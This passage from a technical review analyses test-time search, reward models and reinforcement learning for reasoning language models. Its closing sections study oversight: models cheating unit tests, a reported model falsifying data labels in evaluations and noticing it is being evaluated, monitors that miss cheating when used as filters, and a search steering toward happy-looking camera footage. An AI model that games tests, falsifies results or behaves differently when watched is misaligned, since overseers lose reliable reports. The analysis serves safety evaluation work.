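Selecting the highest-scoring prefix can also fail when most candidates are bad. Suppose that one of 16 prefixes can lead to the right answer and the other 15 are dead ends. If each dead end independently has a 5 per cent chance of outscoring the good prefix, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54 per cent. The search therefore discards the only useful prefix more than half the time, even though the scorer is right in 95 per cent of comparisons between the good prefix and a dead end. Statisticians call this an extreme-value effect because the outcome depends on the largest of many errors rather than on a typical one.

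Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, formalise the argument as a theorem. They assume that a score equals the true value plus a bounded bias and independent, normally distributed noise. For any cutoff, the search must fail if every good prefix scores below it and some dead end scores above it, so the probability of that event is a lower bound on the probability of failure. A weak language model makes both parts of the event more likely, because it produces fewer good prefixes and more dead ends. More candidates make it more likely that a good one is present, but also that some dead end receives a large positive error.

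The risk builds up over a trace. If the search has a 5 per cent chance of losing every good prefix at each step, it still has one after 20 steps only 36 per cent of the time. A wider beam helps considerably if the errors are independent, because the search loses a good prefix only if at least as many dead ends outscore it as the beam has places. In the example with 15 dead ends, the chance of losing the good prefix falls from 54 per cent with one place to 17 per cent with two and 0.5 per cent with four.

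The theorem fits real language models only roughly, because it treats a dead end as final, whereas a model can often notice and correct a mistake. The paper's abstract says that dead ends become more likely to receive misleadingly high scores as reasoning gets deeper, but the theorem assumes that noise shrinks or stays constant with depth. The theorem shows instead that the total risk grows with the number of selections.

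Errors are probably not independent either. If a reward model overrates one prefix, it is likely to overrate others that resemble it, and these can fill the whole beam. The remedy that Joo and Klabjan propose, maximin search, penalises similarity among the kept prefixes. It chooses a fixed number of prefixes to maximise

(sum of the scores) − B · √(sum of all pairwise similarities),

where the second sum counts every ordered pair, including each prefix with itself, and similarity runs from 0 to 1. The penalty is the largest total error that the chosen set could contain if errors vary smoothly between similar prefixes and B limits their size. The program thus maximises the worst case for the true total.

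Suppose B is 0.5 and two nearly identical prefixes score 0.90 and 0.88. Their similarities sum to 4, so the pair has a value of 1.78 − 0.5·2 = 0.78. Replacing the second with a completely different prefix that scores 0.70 gives 1.60 − 0.5·√2 = 0.89, so the program keeps the more varied pair.

Joo and Klabjan tested this with two small language models and a 1.5-billion-parameter process reward model. The table gives accuracy in per cent with a budget of 64 traces.

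| Model and benchmark | Best-of-n | Guided beam search | Maximin search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, GSM8K | 88.4 | 87.5 | 89.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH500 | 76.8 | 76.6 | 78.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, AIME 2024 | 16.7 | 15.6 | 16.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, AIME 2025 | 17.8 | 17.8 | 17.8 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, GSM8K | 89.6 | 91.4 | 91.2 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, MATH500 | 65.8 | 66.4 | 70.2 |
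| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, AIME 2024 | 5.6 | 7.8 | 8.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, AIME 2025 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 7.8 |

Ordinary guided beam search does about as well as best-of-n with the same reward model, so scoring the steps adds little by itself. Maximin search matches or beats best-of-n in every row. The paper reports average gains of 17 to 35 per cent over guided beam search, but the gains calculated from its results are about 3 to 28 per cent, depending on the model and budget. Most of the gain comes from the small AIME sets, where a few extra solutions can double a low score. On GSM8K and MATH500, the change ranges from a loss of 0.2 points to a gain of 4.4 points across both budgets.

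### Guided search against repeated sampling

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared guided beam search with plain repeated sampling as the search grew. They measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one finished trace is correct. They tested Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B on GSM8K and on MATH, the larger set from which MATH500 is drawn. Of the two scorers they used, one estimated the chance of reaching the right answer and the other estimated whether each step was correct.

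With both scorers, guided search started ahead of repeated sampling and then fell behind. The table shows its lead in percentage points for DeepSeekMath on MATH problems, with 1 and 32 finished traces. Level 5 problems are the hardest, and for the last row, the training data for the language model and the scorers contained none of them.

| Problems | Success scorer, 1 trace | Success scorer, 32 traces | Step scorer, 1 trace | Step scorer, 32 traces |
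|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 5, unfamiliar | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

The step scorer did worse with 32 traces in every row, as expected if a prefix should be scored by its chance of success. But its training labels were noisy and sometimes missing, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of what the scorers estimate.

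To find the cause, Yu, Li and Wang completed each prefix several times to see whether it could still lead to a right answer. In 77 to 89 per cent of the failed searches with the success scorer, every step produced at least one usable prefix, but the program discarded them all at some point. Generating more candidates while keeping the same number did not help and sometimes lowered coverage, which fits the extreme-value argument.

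The study compares equal numbers of finished traces, but guided search generated eight candidates for each prefix it kept. Its early lead over a single sample therefore took about eight times as much text, and at 32 traces repeated sampling had higher coverage with about an eighth of the text. Variety also helps coverage. Traces from a guided search often share a beginning and fail together, whereas independent traces give many separate chances of a correct answer. A user who needs one answer still has to choose among the traces, so lower coverage need not mean lower accuracy. In Joo and Klabjan's tests, which measure accuracy, guided beam search improved on every benchmark when the budget rose from 16 to 64.

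Accuracy results for larger tree searches are nevertheless discouraging. Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, used Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct with its own process reward model on 23 mathematical problems. None of the guided tree searches beat best-of-n, although they used more compute. Monte Carlo tree search and beam search were the best of them. The reward model was poor at estimating the chance of success and became less reliable as the reasoning got longer. Best-of-n avoids much of this unreliability because it scores only finished traces.

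Two small experiments by Yu, Li and Wang support the same conclusion. In one, the program finished each prefix once and used the finished trace's score in place of the prefix's. This raised the rate at which it kept at least one usable prefix by 1.7 to 6 points, depending on the benchmark. In the other, the program sampled prefixes with probabilities proportional to exp(score/temperature), which raised the same rate by up to 11.8 points. A temperature of 10 worked best on ordinary MATH problems. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the best candidate is then only 1.1 times as likely to be chosen as the worst, so an almost random choice of eight prefixes kept a usable one more often than choosing the eight with the highest scores.

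### Where step scores help

Liu and colleagues conclude from published comparisons that process reward models often beat whole-trace reward models for selection and search, provided the step scores are reliable. *LATTS* (Uscidda, Trager and colleagues, 2025) is one favourable case. It samples one step at a time and accepts it with a probability equal to its score, which lies between 0 and 1. After a rejection it tries again, up to 32 times, and then falls back on another rule, such as deleting the previous step or starting over. Ignoring the limit, the average number of attempts is 1 divided by the average score of the model's candidates, so LATTS uses more compute on steps that are hard for the model.

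Accepted steps follow a distribution proportional to p·r. Uscidda and colleagues describe this as the optimum for the reward r with a KL penalty, but with their penalty weight of 1 it is the optimum for the reward log r. The distribution over whole traces also differs from p times the product of the step scores, because the program rescales the probabilities at every step. Suppose that two first steps are equally likely and both score 0.9, but every continuation of the first scores 0.1 and every continuation of the second scores 0.9. The program accepts both first steps equally often, whereas weighting traces by the product would make the second nine times as likely as the first. Only backtracking or restarting can correct a poor first step. If the scores estimated the chance of success, the first of these steps would already score lower than the second.

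On MATH500, with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter process reward model, LATTS matched the best accuracy of guided beam search while generating about 50 times fewer tokens. This is strong evidence that good step scores can reduce the number of tokens generated. But the token count excludes the computation used by the reward model, which was about seven times the size of the model it guided.

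Golowich and colleagues also report success with sequential Monte Carlo. They ran it with 32 prefixes a hundred times on each MATH500 problem, did the same with best-of-32, and found sequential Monte Carlo more accurate on most problems. When they switched a language model from the behaviour of one prompt to that of another, the quality of the intermediate scores predicted how closely the output matched the target, as expected from their theory. On mathematical problems, however, accuracy was often higher when the scores were further from their exact values. The method may therefore work well for reasons other than faithful sampling from its target, like the power samplers that Talwar and colleagues examined.

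In *Your Reward Function for RL is Your Best PRM for Search*, Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) make the broader claim that the best guide for a search is the reward learned during reinforcement learning. They train a discriminator to distinguish stored correct traces from the language model's current ones, and train the language model to answer correctly and to fool the discriminator. At test time, the discriminator's score guides the search.

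The exact prefix weight gives some support for this idea. If the stored traces are the model's own correct traces, a prefix h appears among them c(h)/c(start) times as often as it does among ordinary samples. A perfect discriminator would score h by the logarithm of this ratio, which equals the logarithm of h's chance of success up to an additive constant. In practice, some of the stored traces come from earlier versions of the model, and the discriminator makes mistakes.

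The experiments do not show that this reward model is the best guide for step-by-step search. Jin and colleagues compared it with other process reward models only under best-of-64, where it beat two of them by averages of 2.4 and 1.4 per cent. They tested beam search and Monte Carlo tree search only with their own reward model, and both beat majority voting. In a comparison with PRIME, a similar method, their full system averaged 61.3 per cent and PRIME 55.6. But their language model was already 5.1 points better without search, and best-of-64 added only slightly more to its score (6.0 points) than to PRIME's (5.4).

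## Reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning

Models built for hard problems are often trained by reinforcement learning, as was the language model that Jin and colleagues trained. This changes the weights so that the model earns more reward, and even a single sample drawn without search no longer follows the base model's likelihood. Searching over the model's traces therefore adds a second objective to the one already in the weights.

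### Training with checkable rewards

For mathematics and programming, the reward usually comes from a program that compares the final answer with a known solution or runs unit tests. A correct trace earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. GRPO, the algorithm that Karan and Du used for comparison, repeats four steps:

1. The model writes a group of traces, often eight, for the same problem.
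2. The checker gives each trace its reward.
3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the trace's advantage.
4. It adjusts the weights to make traces with a positive advantage more probable and traces with a negative advantage less probable.

If two of eight traces are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. All the tokens in a trace share its advantage, so a pointless detour in a correct trace gets as much credit as the decisive step. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that if all the traces fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the reward on that problem. With groups of eight, this happens 92 per cent of the time on a problem the model solves once in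 a hundred attempts.

### When training and selection share a target

If training maximises the average reward r minus β times the KL divergence from the base model p, its target is the distribution proportional to p·exp(r/β). Soft best-of-n with the same reward and β has the same target. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes such training as a filter because it leaves the relative odds of equally rewarded traces unchanged.

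As β approaches zero, the target becomes the base model restricted to correct traces. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, calls this the filtered model. A program can sample from it without training by drawing traces from the base model until a perfect checker accepts one. In our six-trace example, training and this search both return B, C and D with probabilities 0.40, 0.36 and 0.24. The search needs the checker for every new problem, whereas a trained model can apply what it learned to problems whose answers nobody knows.

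In practice, training often has a different target, and *SAGE* (2026) lists several recent methods that remove the KL penalty. Dymetman shows that the average reward alone has no unique optimum if more than one output is correct. A model that always wrote trace B would score as well as the filtered model, so which optimum training approaches depends on the algorithm and on chance.

A penalty does not fully solve the problem, because a neural network cannot represent every distribution exactly. Dymetman compares two imperfect models in an example with three correct outputs and two wrong ones. The first is right 93 per cent of the time and keeps the base model's proportions among the correct outputs. The second is right 98 per cent of the time but writes one correct output 88 per cent of the time. In this example, the second model scores higher on the objective whenever β is below about 0.064.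 Dymetman argues that lowering β therefore tends to concentrate a real model on a few correct outputs instead of bringing it closer to the filtered model. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) observes that trained models write less varied correct responses, although the formula gives no reason to change the ratios among them. Dymetman's argument may help to explain why.

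### What a search adds to a trained model

If training does reach its target, we can write down what a later search does. Let r₁ and β₁ belong to the training and r₂ and β₂ to the search. The trained model p₁ is proportional to p·exp(r₁/β₁), and the search aims at

p₁ · exp(r₂/β₂), which is proportional to p · exp( r₁/β₁ + r₂/β₂ ).

The two rewards add up, each divided by its β. If both rewards check correctness in the same way, the search continues the optimisation that training began. With both values of β at 0.5, a model that was right 20 per cent of the time reaches 65 per cent after training and 93 per cent after the search. If the search uses a flawed reward model instead, it can favour traces that training never rewarded. The limits on best-of-n also shift, because n draws can raise a trace's probability at most n-fold relative to p₁, which may already be far from the base model.

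Scores computed from the model's own probabilities change their meaning too, since

log p₁(y) = log p(y) + r₁(y)/β₁ − log Z.

After reinforcement learning, a search for probable traces partly optimises the training reward. In our example, training on correctness with β₁ = 0.5 raises the chance of a correct trace from 0.50 to 0.88, and the most probable trace changes from A to B, which is correct. Sampling from the fourth power of the trained model's probabilities then raises the chance to 0.999, whereas the same power lowered it to 0.25 for the base model. Results about sharpening a base model may therefore not carry over to a trained one, or vice versa.

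### Search inside one trace

A reasoning model often writes what resembles a search within a single trace. It makes an attempt, checks it, finds a mistake and starts again. No outside program selects among finished traces. The output is a plain sample from p₁, so it does not depart from the trained model's likelihood. It departs from the base model's likelihood only because of training, and the objective is whatever training rewarded. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a trace with three failed attempts before the right answer gets the same reward as a direct solution.

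Such behaviour can grow without being rewarded directly. Zhang, Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), using a reward of +1 for a correct final answer and −1 otherwise. During training, the median trace grew from 521 to 3,917 tokens. On competition problems, the trained model used the word "Wait" about 5.7 times per response, compared with 0.3 for the base model.

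Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) show how much the objective matters in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*. They trained small models from scratch on CountDown, a game of combining four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. One model learned from written records of a depth-first search, including its dead ends. Another learned only from correct solutions and searched by drawing several samples, which were then checked for a correct one. With equal test-time computation, the first model did worse than the second on CountDown, but a model similar to the first did better on Sudoku.

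On CountDown, the backtracking model had learned to imitate a particular search, and its mistakes resembled those in the search records. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for reaching the target, and it developed a different strategy. It solved nearly 70 per cent of unseen problems, while the search that produced its training records solved 57 per cent of the problems in that data. This training used no new problems, so the improvement probably came from the change of objective. The models were specialised, with 17 million parameters, and the game had 1,152 possible paths, so the result shows that such an improvement is possible but not how common it is in large models.

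A public debate about o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI announced in 2024, concerned the difference between the two kinds of search. Many observers inferred from OpenAI's statements that o1 ran a search at test time. The Interconnects newsletter article *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* (2024) argued that o1 wrote one long trace and that all the searching had happened during reinforcement learning. An earlier post in the newsletter had proposed that a verifier chose among candidate steps.

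The main public evidence was OpenAI's chart of accuracy rising with test-time computation. An Interconnects article explained how such a chart could be produced without search, by drawing many traces for each problem, grouping them by length and plotting each group's accuracy. The chart therefore could not settle whether the model used search, and the article was informed speculation by an outsider. The answer matters because selecting among several parallel traces adds the selector's objective to the training objective, which is the only one that applies when a product writes a single trace.

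### Does training only sharpen the base model?

If reinforcement learning only makes the base model's correct traces more frequent, a good enough search over the base model could replace that training. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. They compared Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after training with checkable rewards.

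The trained models were ahead with one sample, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematical problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine percentage points at k = 128. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent while pass@256 fell. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the base models' success. Yue and colleagues read the traces for the hardest GSM8K problems that the base model had solved, and found at least one trace with valid reasoning for 24 of 25 problems.

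A small example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose a base model solves one problem half the time and another 2 per cent of the time, while the trained model solves the first 95 per cent of the time and never solves the second. With one sample per problem, the average chance of solving a problem is 26 per cent for the base model and 47.5 per cent for the trained one. With 256 samples, the average chance that at least one is correct is more than 99 per cent for the base model and 50 per cent for the trained one.

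The KL-regularised optimum cannot produce such a crossing. It multiplies the odds of a correct trace by exp(1/β) on every problem, so pass@k would rise for every k wherever the base model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. The fall in pass@k is therefore evidence that real training does not reach this optimum. Yue and colleagues left out the KL penalty in their main comparison of algorithms. When they added one with a weight of 0.001, pass@1 was similar but pass@128 was much lower, which would be surprising if the penalty preserved variety. But at that weight, moving 100 nats from the base model is penalised by only 0.1 of a reward point, so the penalty was probably too weak to test whether it preserves variety.

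In the same study, the base model's pass@256 on new problems similar to the training set exceeded the trained models' pass@1 by more than 40 points for every algorithm tested. Reinforcement learning thus achieved only part of the gain that a perfect checker could have achieved by selecting from 256 base-model samples.

The stronger claim, that the trained models' reasoning already exists in the base models, has weaker support. Yue and colleagues found that the base model gave the trained model's responses about the same probability per token as the more probable of its own responses, but they checked this on only two problems. A base model also gives some probability to almost any text, so whether reasoning "already exists" in it is a matter of degree. A base model that fails at pass@256 may still give a correct solution some probability, but too little for the solution to turn up in 256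 attempts.

Cai and colleagues report that training can raise pass@256. They drew 256 samples per problem to find problems at or just beyond the limit of a model's ability, trained the model on a teacher's solutions to about 20 of them, and then applied GRPO. After three rounds, average pass@256 across five models was 9.8 percentage points above the starting models, whereas GRPO alone lowered it by 0.5. This is good evidence that training can extend the limit, but the teacher's solutions gave the models outside information. Yue and colleagues had already found that a model trained on traces from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 had a higher pass@k than its base model at every k. Neither result shows that reinforcement learning alone finds solutions beyond the base model's practical reach.

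### Borrowing a few tokens

Zhang and colleagues addressed the dispute by intervening while the base model was generating text. Their main test used 120 problems from AIME 2022 to 2025, with 16 samples per problem and a limit of 8,192 tokens. Reinforcement learning had raised pass@1 from 10.0 to 19.3 per cent, and they measured how much of this gain each intervention recovered.

The first method tried, power sampling from the base model, gave no consistent gain on AIME. With the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, it scored 13.8 per cent on AIME 2025, compared with 9.6 for ordinary sampling and 13.3 for greedy decoding. On AIME 2024, it scored 9.6 per cent, below both other methods. On MATH500, it gained 2.4 to 3.5 points over ordinary sampling with three base models but remained about 10 points behind their trained versions. Ordinary sampling used a temperature of 0.6, which already favours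 probable tokens, so the gain is smaller than it would be over sampling at temperature 1.

They then combined the two models. At each position, a program compares the two models' most probable tokens. If these match, the program samples the next token from the base model as usual, and if they differ, it uses the trained model's most probable token. The tokens differed at only about 4 per cent of positions, yet pass@1 rose to 18.4 per cent, recovering 90.5 per cent of the gain from reinforcement learning (95 per cent confidence interval 77.0 to 108.6).

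Further interventions tested simpler explanations. The table gives the results on the 120 AIME problems in per cent.

| Method | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0 | 30.0 |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2 | 35.0 |
| Same start, with the base model's top token where the models disagree | 14.7 | 36.7 |
| Base model, with "Wait" inserted by a fixed rule | 4.5 | 20.8 |
| Trained model's top token where the models disagree | 18.4 | 43.3 |
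| Trained model | 19.3 | 40.0 |

The trained model usually starts with "Alright", and this word alone recovers about a third of the gain. Later borrowed tokens add another 5.2 points. Most of that benefit comes from the trained model's choices, since using the base model's own top token at the same kind of position adds only 1.5 points. Imitating the trained model's visible habits does not work. A rule that inserted "Wait" whether or not the reasoning needed a check cut accuracy by more than half. In 38 successful responses, about three quarters of the borrowed tokens were ordinary changes of wording, and less than 3 per cent were pause words and similar markers.

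The borrowed tokens make up only four per cent of an average response, or about 250 tokens, but they influence the rest because the base model continues from text that includes them. The combined responses averaged 6,217 tokens, close to the trained model's 6,504 and nearly twice the base model's 3,248. The trained model also runs at every position to determine where the two models disagree, so it supplies more information than the small share of borrowed tokens suggests.

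The method also kept more variety. In a larger run, the base and trained models had almost the same pass@256, at 61.6 and 61.4 per cent, while the combination reached 67.5 per cent. Its lead is statistically significant over the trained model but falls just short of significance over the base model. A mixture that used one of the two models for each whole response had about the same pass@1 as the combination, but its pass@256 was only 61.5 per cent. The trained model therefore seems to lose more variety than its useful decisions require.

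These results count against the view that reinforcement learning merely does what existing samplers do with the base model's likelihood. They are weaker evidence against sharpening in principle, because a token that is not the base model's first choice can still begin a more probable complete trace. The power distribution might therefore also favour some of the borrowed tokens. Talwar and colleagues' doubts about whether power samplers reach their target also apply here. Power sampling also raised the share of AIME responses without a final answer from 12.2 to 22.4 per cent, which lowers accuracy whatever the quality of the reasoning.

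Most of the detailed evidence comes from one pair of 4-billion-parameter models. On MATH500, borrowing tokens recovered 87 to 107 per cent of the gain for three pairs, including one from the Llama family, and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen pair showed a similar pattern on AIME. But the tests of opening words and fixed rules used only the main pair. All the trained models also used the same training recipe, so we cannot tell from them whether larger models or much longer training would change more than a few decisions. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not establish that reinforcement learning creates reasoning paths unavailable to the base model.

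### Moving a search into the weights

Developers can also run a search first and train the model on its results. In expert iteration, a program samples many traces, keeps those that a checker accepts, trains the model on them with ordinary next-token training, and repeats with the improved model. If the checker is perfect, the kept traces for a problem are samples from the filtered model. Raising their likelihood minimises KL(filtered model‖trained model), the reverse of the direction used in the penalty. Dymetman notes that this divergence can stay finite, while KL(trained model‖filtered model) is infinite for any model that still produces some wrong traces. Minimising KL(filtered model‖trained model) also penalises a model for giving too little probability to any correct trace, so it should preserve variety better.

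Reinforcement learning trains the model on the search's output, so the contrast between likelihood and search objective disappears. A plain sample from the resulting model follows both its likelihood and the earlier search's objective. Training also carries the checker's errors into the weights, so if the checker accepts right answers reached by bad reasoning, that reasoning becomes more probable.

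Best-of-n distillation methods, such as BOND and Gui and colleagues' BoNBoN, train a model to write in one attempt what best-of-n would have selected. This saves computation at test time, but anyone who counts only the test-time samples will underestimate how strongly the whole system optimises its score. Suppose a model imitates best-of-4 perfectly. If U(y) is the chance that a sample from the original model scores no higher than y, the chance for the new model is U(y)⁴. Selecting the best of four samples from the new model with the same scorer raises this to U(y)¹⁶, which is equivalent to best-of-16 from the original model. In our example, distillation raises accuracy from 0.50 to 0.80, and a further best-of-4 lowers it to 0.52, the accuracy of best-of-16.

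### Training for the search that follows

A model trained to give one good sample may be a poor starting point for a search. In Qin and colleagues' experiment, reinforcement learning also improved the model that wrote direct solutions, which then solved 82 of 200 unseen problems on the first attempt. The original model could already solve these within 64 samples. But the trained model's samples had become so similar that drawing more no longer helped much.

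Ordinary training on correct answers can have the same effect, because it keeps raising the model's confidence. Suppose a model puts nearly all its probability on one answer to a new problem, and that answer is wrong. If the right answer has a probability of 0.1 per cent, 64 samples will include it only 6 per cent of the time. If a less confident model gives it 2 per cent, 64 samples will include it 73 per cent of the time. This difference in probability barely changes pass@1 but greatly changes pass@64.

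Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Compute Aligned Training*, adjust training to the search that will follow. If one sample is correct with probability c, then pass@N is 1 − (1 − c)^N, and a small increase in c raises it by

N · (1 − c)^(N−1)

times that increase. They use this factor to weight each example in reinforcement learning, and a version for logarithms in ordinary training. With N = 64, the factor is 34 when c is 0.01 and practically zero when c is 0.5. Training then stops spending effort on problems that 64 samples would solve anyway. For majority voting, the weight is largest where the correct answer is close to winning. For best-of-n, it is largest for the highest-scoring outputs.

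Compared with ordinary training on correct answers, training Mistral-7B-Instruct for pass@64 lowered its pass@1 on MATH from 15.8 to 13.5 per cent and raised its pass@64 from 59.8 to 67.6 per cent. In reinforcement learning, training for pass@16 raised pass@32 from 35.8 to 40.0 per cent. Training for a majority vote of 16 raised the vote's accuracy from 23.6 per cent after ordinary training to 25.9 per cent, a difference of little more than one standard error.

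The gain in pass@64 is useful only with a checker that can find the correct sample. Without one, the user has a slightly less accurate model. The best training therefore depends on the search method and the number of samples it draws. The experiments cover one older language model with low accuracy, and simple searches whose chance of success has a convenient formula. Ousherovitch and Tewari leave tree search to future work, because its output may not depend on the model's probabilities in any simple way.

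## Testing and overseeing a model that is deployed with a search

The search a model will be deployed with matters for testing the model as well as for training it. If a product draws 64 traces and a selector chooses which one to return, users see only the combined result of the model and the selector, but a safety test on single samples leaves out the selector.

### How selection changes the rate of a rare behaviour

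Suppose that a model cheats a unit test in 1 of 10,000 traces and that a product uses best-of-64. If the scorer always prefers cheating traces, the product returns one whenever the 64 draws include one. The probability is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^64 ≈ 0.0064,

or 0.64 per cent. If the scorer is indifferent, so that cheating traces are spread evenly over its ranking, the rate stays at 0.01 per cent. If it always ranks cheating traces last, the product cheats only when all 64 traces do, which has a probability of 10⁻²⁵⁶.

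For cases in between, when cheating is rare, best-of-n multiplies its frequency by about n·u^(n−1), where u is the share of traces that score below the cheating ones.

| Where the cheating traces rank | Outputs that cheat at n = 64 |
|---|---|
| Always first | 0.64% |
| Above 99% of traces | 0.34% |
| Above 95% of traces | 0.025% |
| Spread evenly | 0.010% |
| Above 90% of traces | 0.0008% |
| Always last | practically none |

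When a search keeps the highest-scoring of 64 draws, a behaviour whose traces all score about the same becomes more common only if those traces rank in about the top 6 per cent. If cheating traces score higher than 90 per cent of all traces, the search still makes cheating 12 times rarer, because one of the other draws nearly always scores higher.

To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 traces, a tester needs about 30,000 single samples. If the scorer always ranks traces with the behaviour highest, about 470 outputs of the complete system are enough. Producing those outputs still takes about 30,000 traces, so the computation is the same, but the tester has 64 times fewer outputs to read.

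Conversely, if 30,000 single samples contain no cheating, we can be 95 per cent confident that the model cheats in fewer than 1 in 10,000 traces. The n-fold bound then guarantees only that the best-of-64 system cheats in fewer than 0.64 per cent of outputs. Lowering that limit to 1 in 10,000 without testing the scorer would take about 1.9 million samples with no cheating.

Real models show such rare behaviours. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test by Apollo Research, an organisation that examines models for deception. In a simulated research task, GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. If we treat each run as an independent draw, a best-of-64 system using Astra would return falsified labels about 10 per cent of the time if its scorer ranked them highest. A best-of-4 system using Sol would return them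 about 83 per cent of the time with the same scorer, and about 1.7 per cent of the time with a scorer that ranked them lowest.

Selection also magnifies any error in the measured rate. Astra's traces mentioned being evaluated in 41 to 51 per cent of Apollo's samples, depending on the reasoning setting. Partly for this reason, Apollo does not treat the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about the model's alignment. If Astra falsified labels in 1.7 per cent of runs in real use, ten times the measured rate, a search over 64 draws would in the worst case select a run with falsified labels 67 per cent of the time.

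A tester can score one large set of single traces and use the formula U^n − L^n to estimate how often best-of-n would return each trace, without running a new experiment for every n. The estimate is reliable only if the set is much larger than n, because the result depends on the few highest-scoring traces.

### What existing tests measure

Some safety tests include a selector, though it isn't described as one. OpenAI tests Astra against automated attackers that try over several turns to obtain harmful help, and reports results for different numbers of attempts. With n attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. The attacker acts as a scorer that always prefers the bad behaviour. Because the attackers adapt to earlier answers, the attempts are not independent and the n-fold bound doesn't apply.

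*Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Preference Re-ranking* (2025) comes closer to testing a deployed selector. It uses several reward signals to choose among four responses to prompts from two safety datasets. The paper reports that choosing by a signal from the model's last layer gave more toxic outputs than choosing by a weighted combination of all layers, but contradicts this by stating that the combination does worse in each category of unsafe content. On either reading, the choice of scorer affected the toxicity of the outputs.

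Tests of capability can miss the effect of a search. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI has proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, based on perplexity together with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, so it is another way of expressing likelihood. Adding a search does not change the model's perplexity, even if the complete system solves many more problems. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges a similar limitation, that perplexity does not capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A limit based on perplexity alone would therefore treat a model as equally capable with or without a search.

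### Selection as a safeguard

A scorer that detects a bad behaviour and ranks it last can make a deployed system safer than the model alone. This protection depends mainly on how the scorer ranks instances of the behaviour that it fails to detect.

Suppose again that the model cheats in 1 of 10,000 traces, and that the scorer recognises 80 per cent of these and ranks them last. If it ranks the other 20 per cent like ordinary traces, the rate of cheating falls to a fifth, or 0.002 per cent, and drawing more traces will not lower it further. If it ranks them at the top instead, best-of-64 selects a cheating trace 0.13 per cent of the time, 13 times as often as a single sample would contain one. This could happen if a program discards the traces that a safety filter flags and then chooses the remaining trace that passes the most tests, because a cheating trace that the filter misses passes them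 all.

Using a monitor as a filter also makes it less useful as a later check. If the program discards every trace that the monitor flags, any cheating that remains is cheating the monitor missed, so running the same monitor on the output will find nothing. To find out how well the filter works, an overseer needs a different monitor, or people to read a sample of the outputs.

A scorer that works well for selection may still be a poor reward for training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks all outputs correctly is always optimal for best-of-n, but can do worse than a less accurate one in reinforcement learning from human feedback.

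### Can a search make a predictor act like an agent?

If selection can make a system safer or less safe than its model, it might also give the system a goal that the model lacks. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) discusses a thought experiment that raises this possibility. The thought experiment comes from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a report by Christiano and others about a model that predicts what a set of cameras will show.

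Hubinger and colleagues assume that the predictor is myopic, meaning that it makes each prediction as accurate as possible, even if a different prediction would make later ones easier. Such a model would not take over resources to predict better. But suppose that a program uses it to predict what the cameras will show after each possible action, and always takes the action with the most happy people in the predicted footage. The program might then choose an action after which people only look happy on camera. The complete system pursues the goal of happy-looking footage, although the predictor was trained only to predict. A more accurate predictor would make the system better at achieving this goal, and a longer list of actions would give it more ways to do so.

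In the thought experiment, the predictor scores every possible action, however strange. In best-of-n, the language model instead supplies the candidates, and something else usually scores them. One can therefore reply that a search over a model's own samples stays close to what the model would have written anyway.

For selection among whole traces, the n-fold bound supports this reply, whatever the scorer rewards. It also limits goal-directedness as MacDermott and colleagues measure it, if we use the model's own distribution p as the baseline instead of random behaviour. The measure then asks how much better the distribution t, proportional to p·exp(r/β), predicts the search's outputs than p does, for the best choice of β. If the search returns traces with distribution q, that advantage is

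Σ q(y) · log( t(y)/p(y) ) = KL(q‖p) − KL(q‖t) ≤ KL(q‖p) ≤ log n.

A search that picks one of 64 whole traces therefore cannot score above 4.2 nats for any goal.

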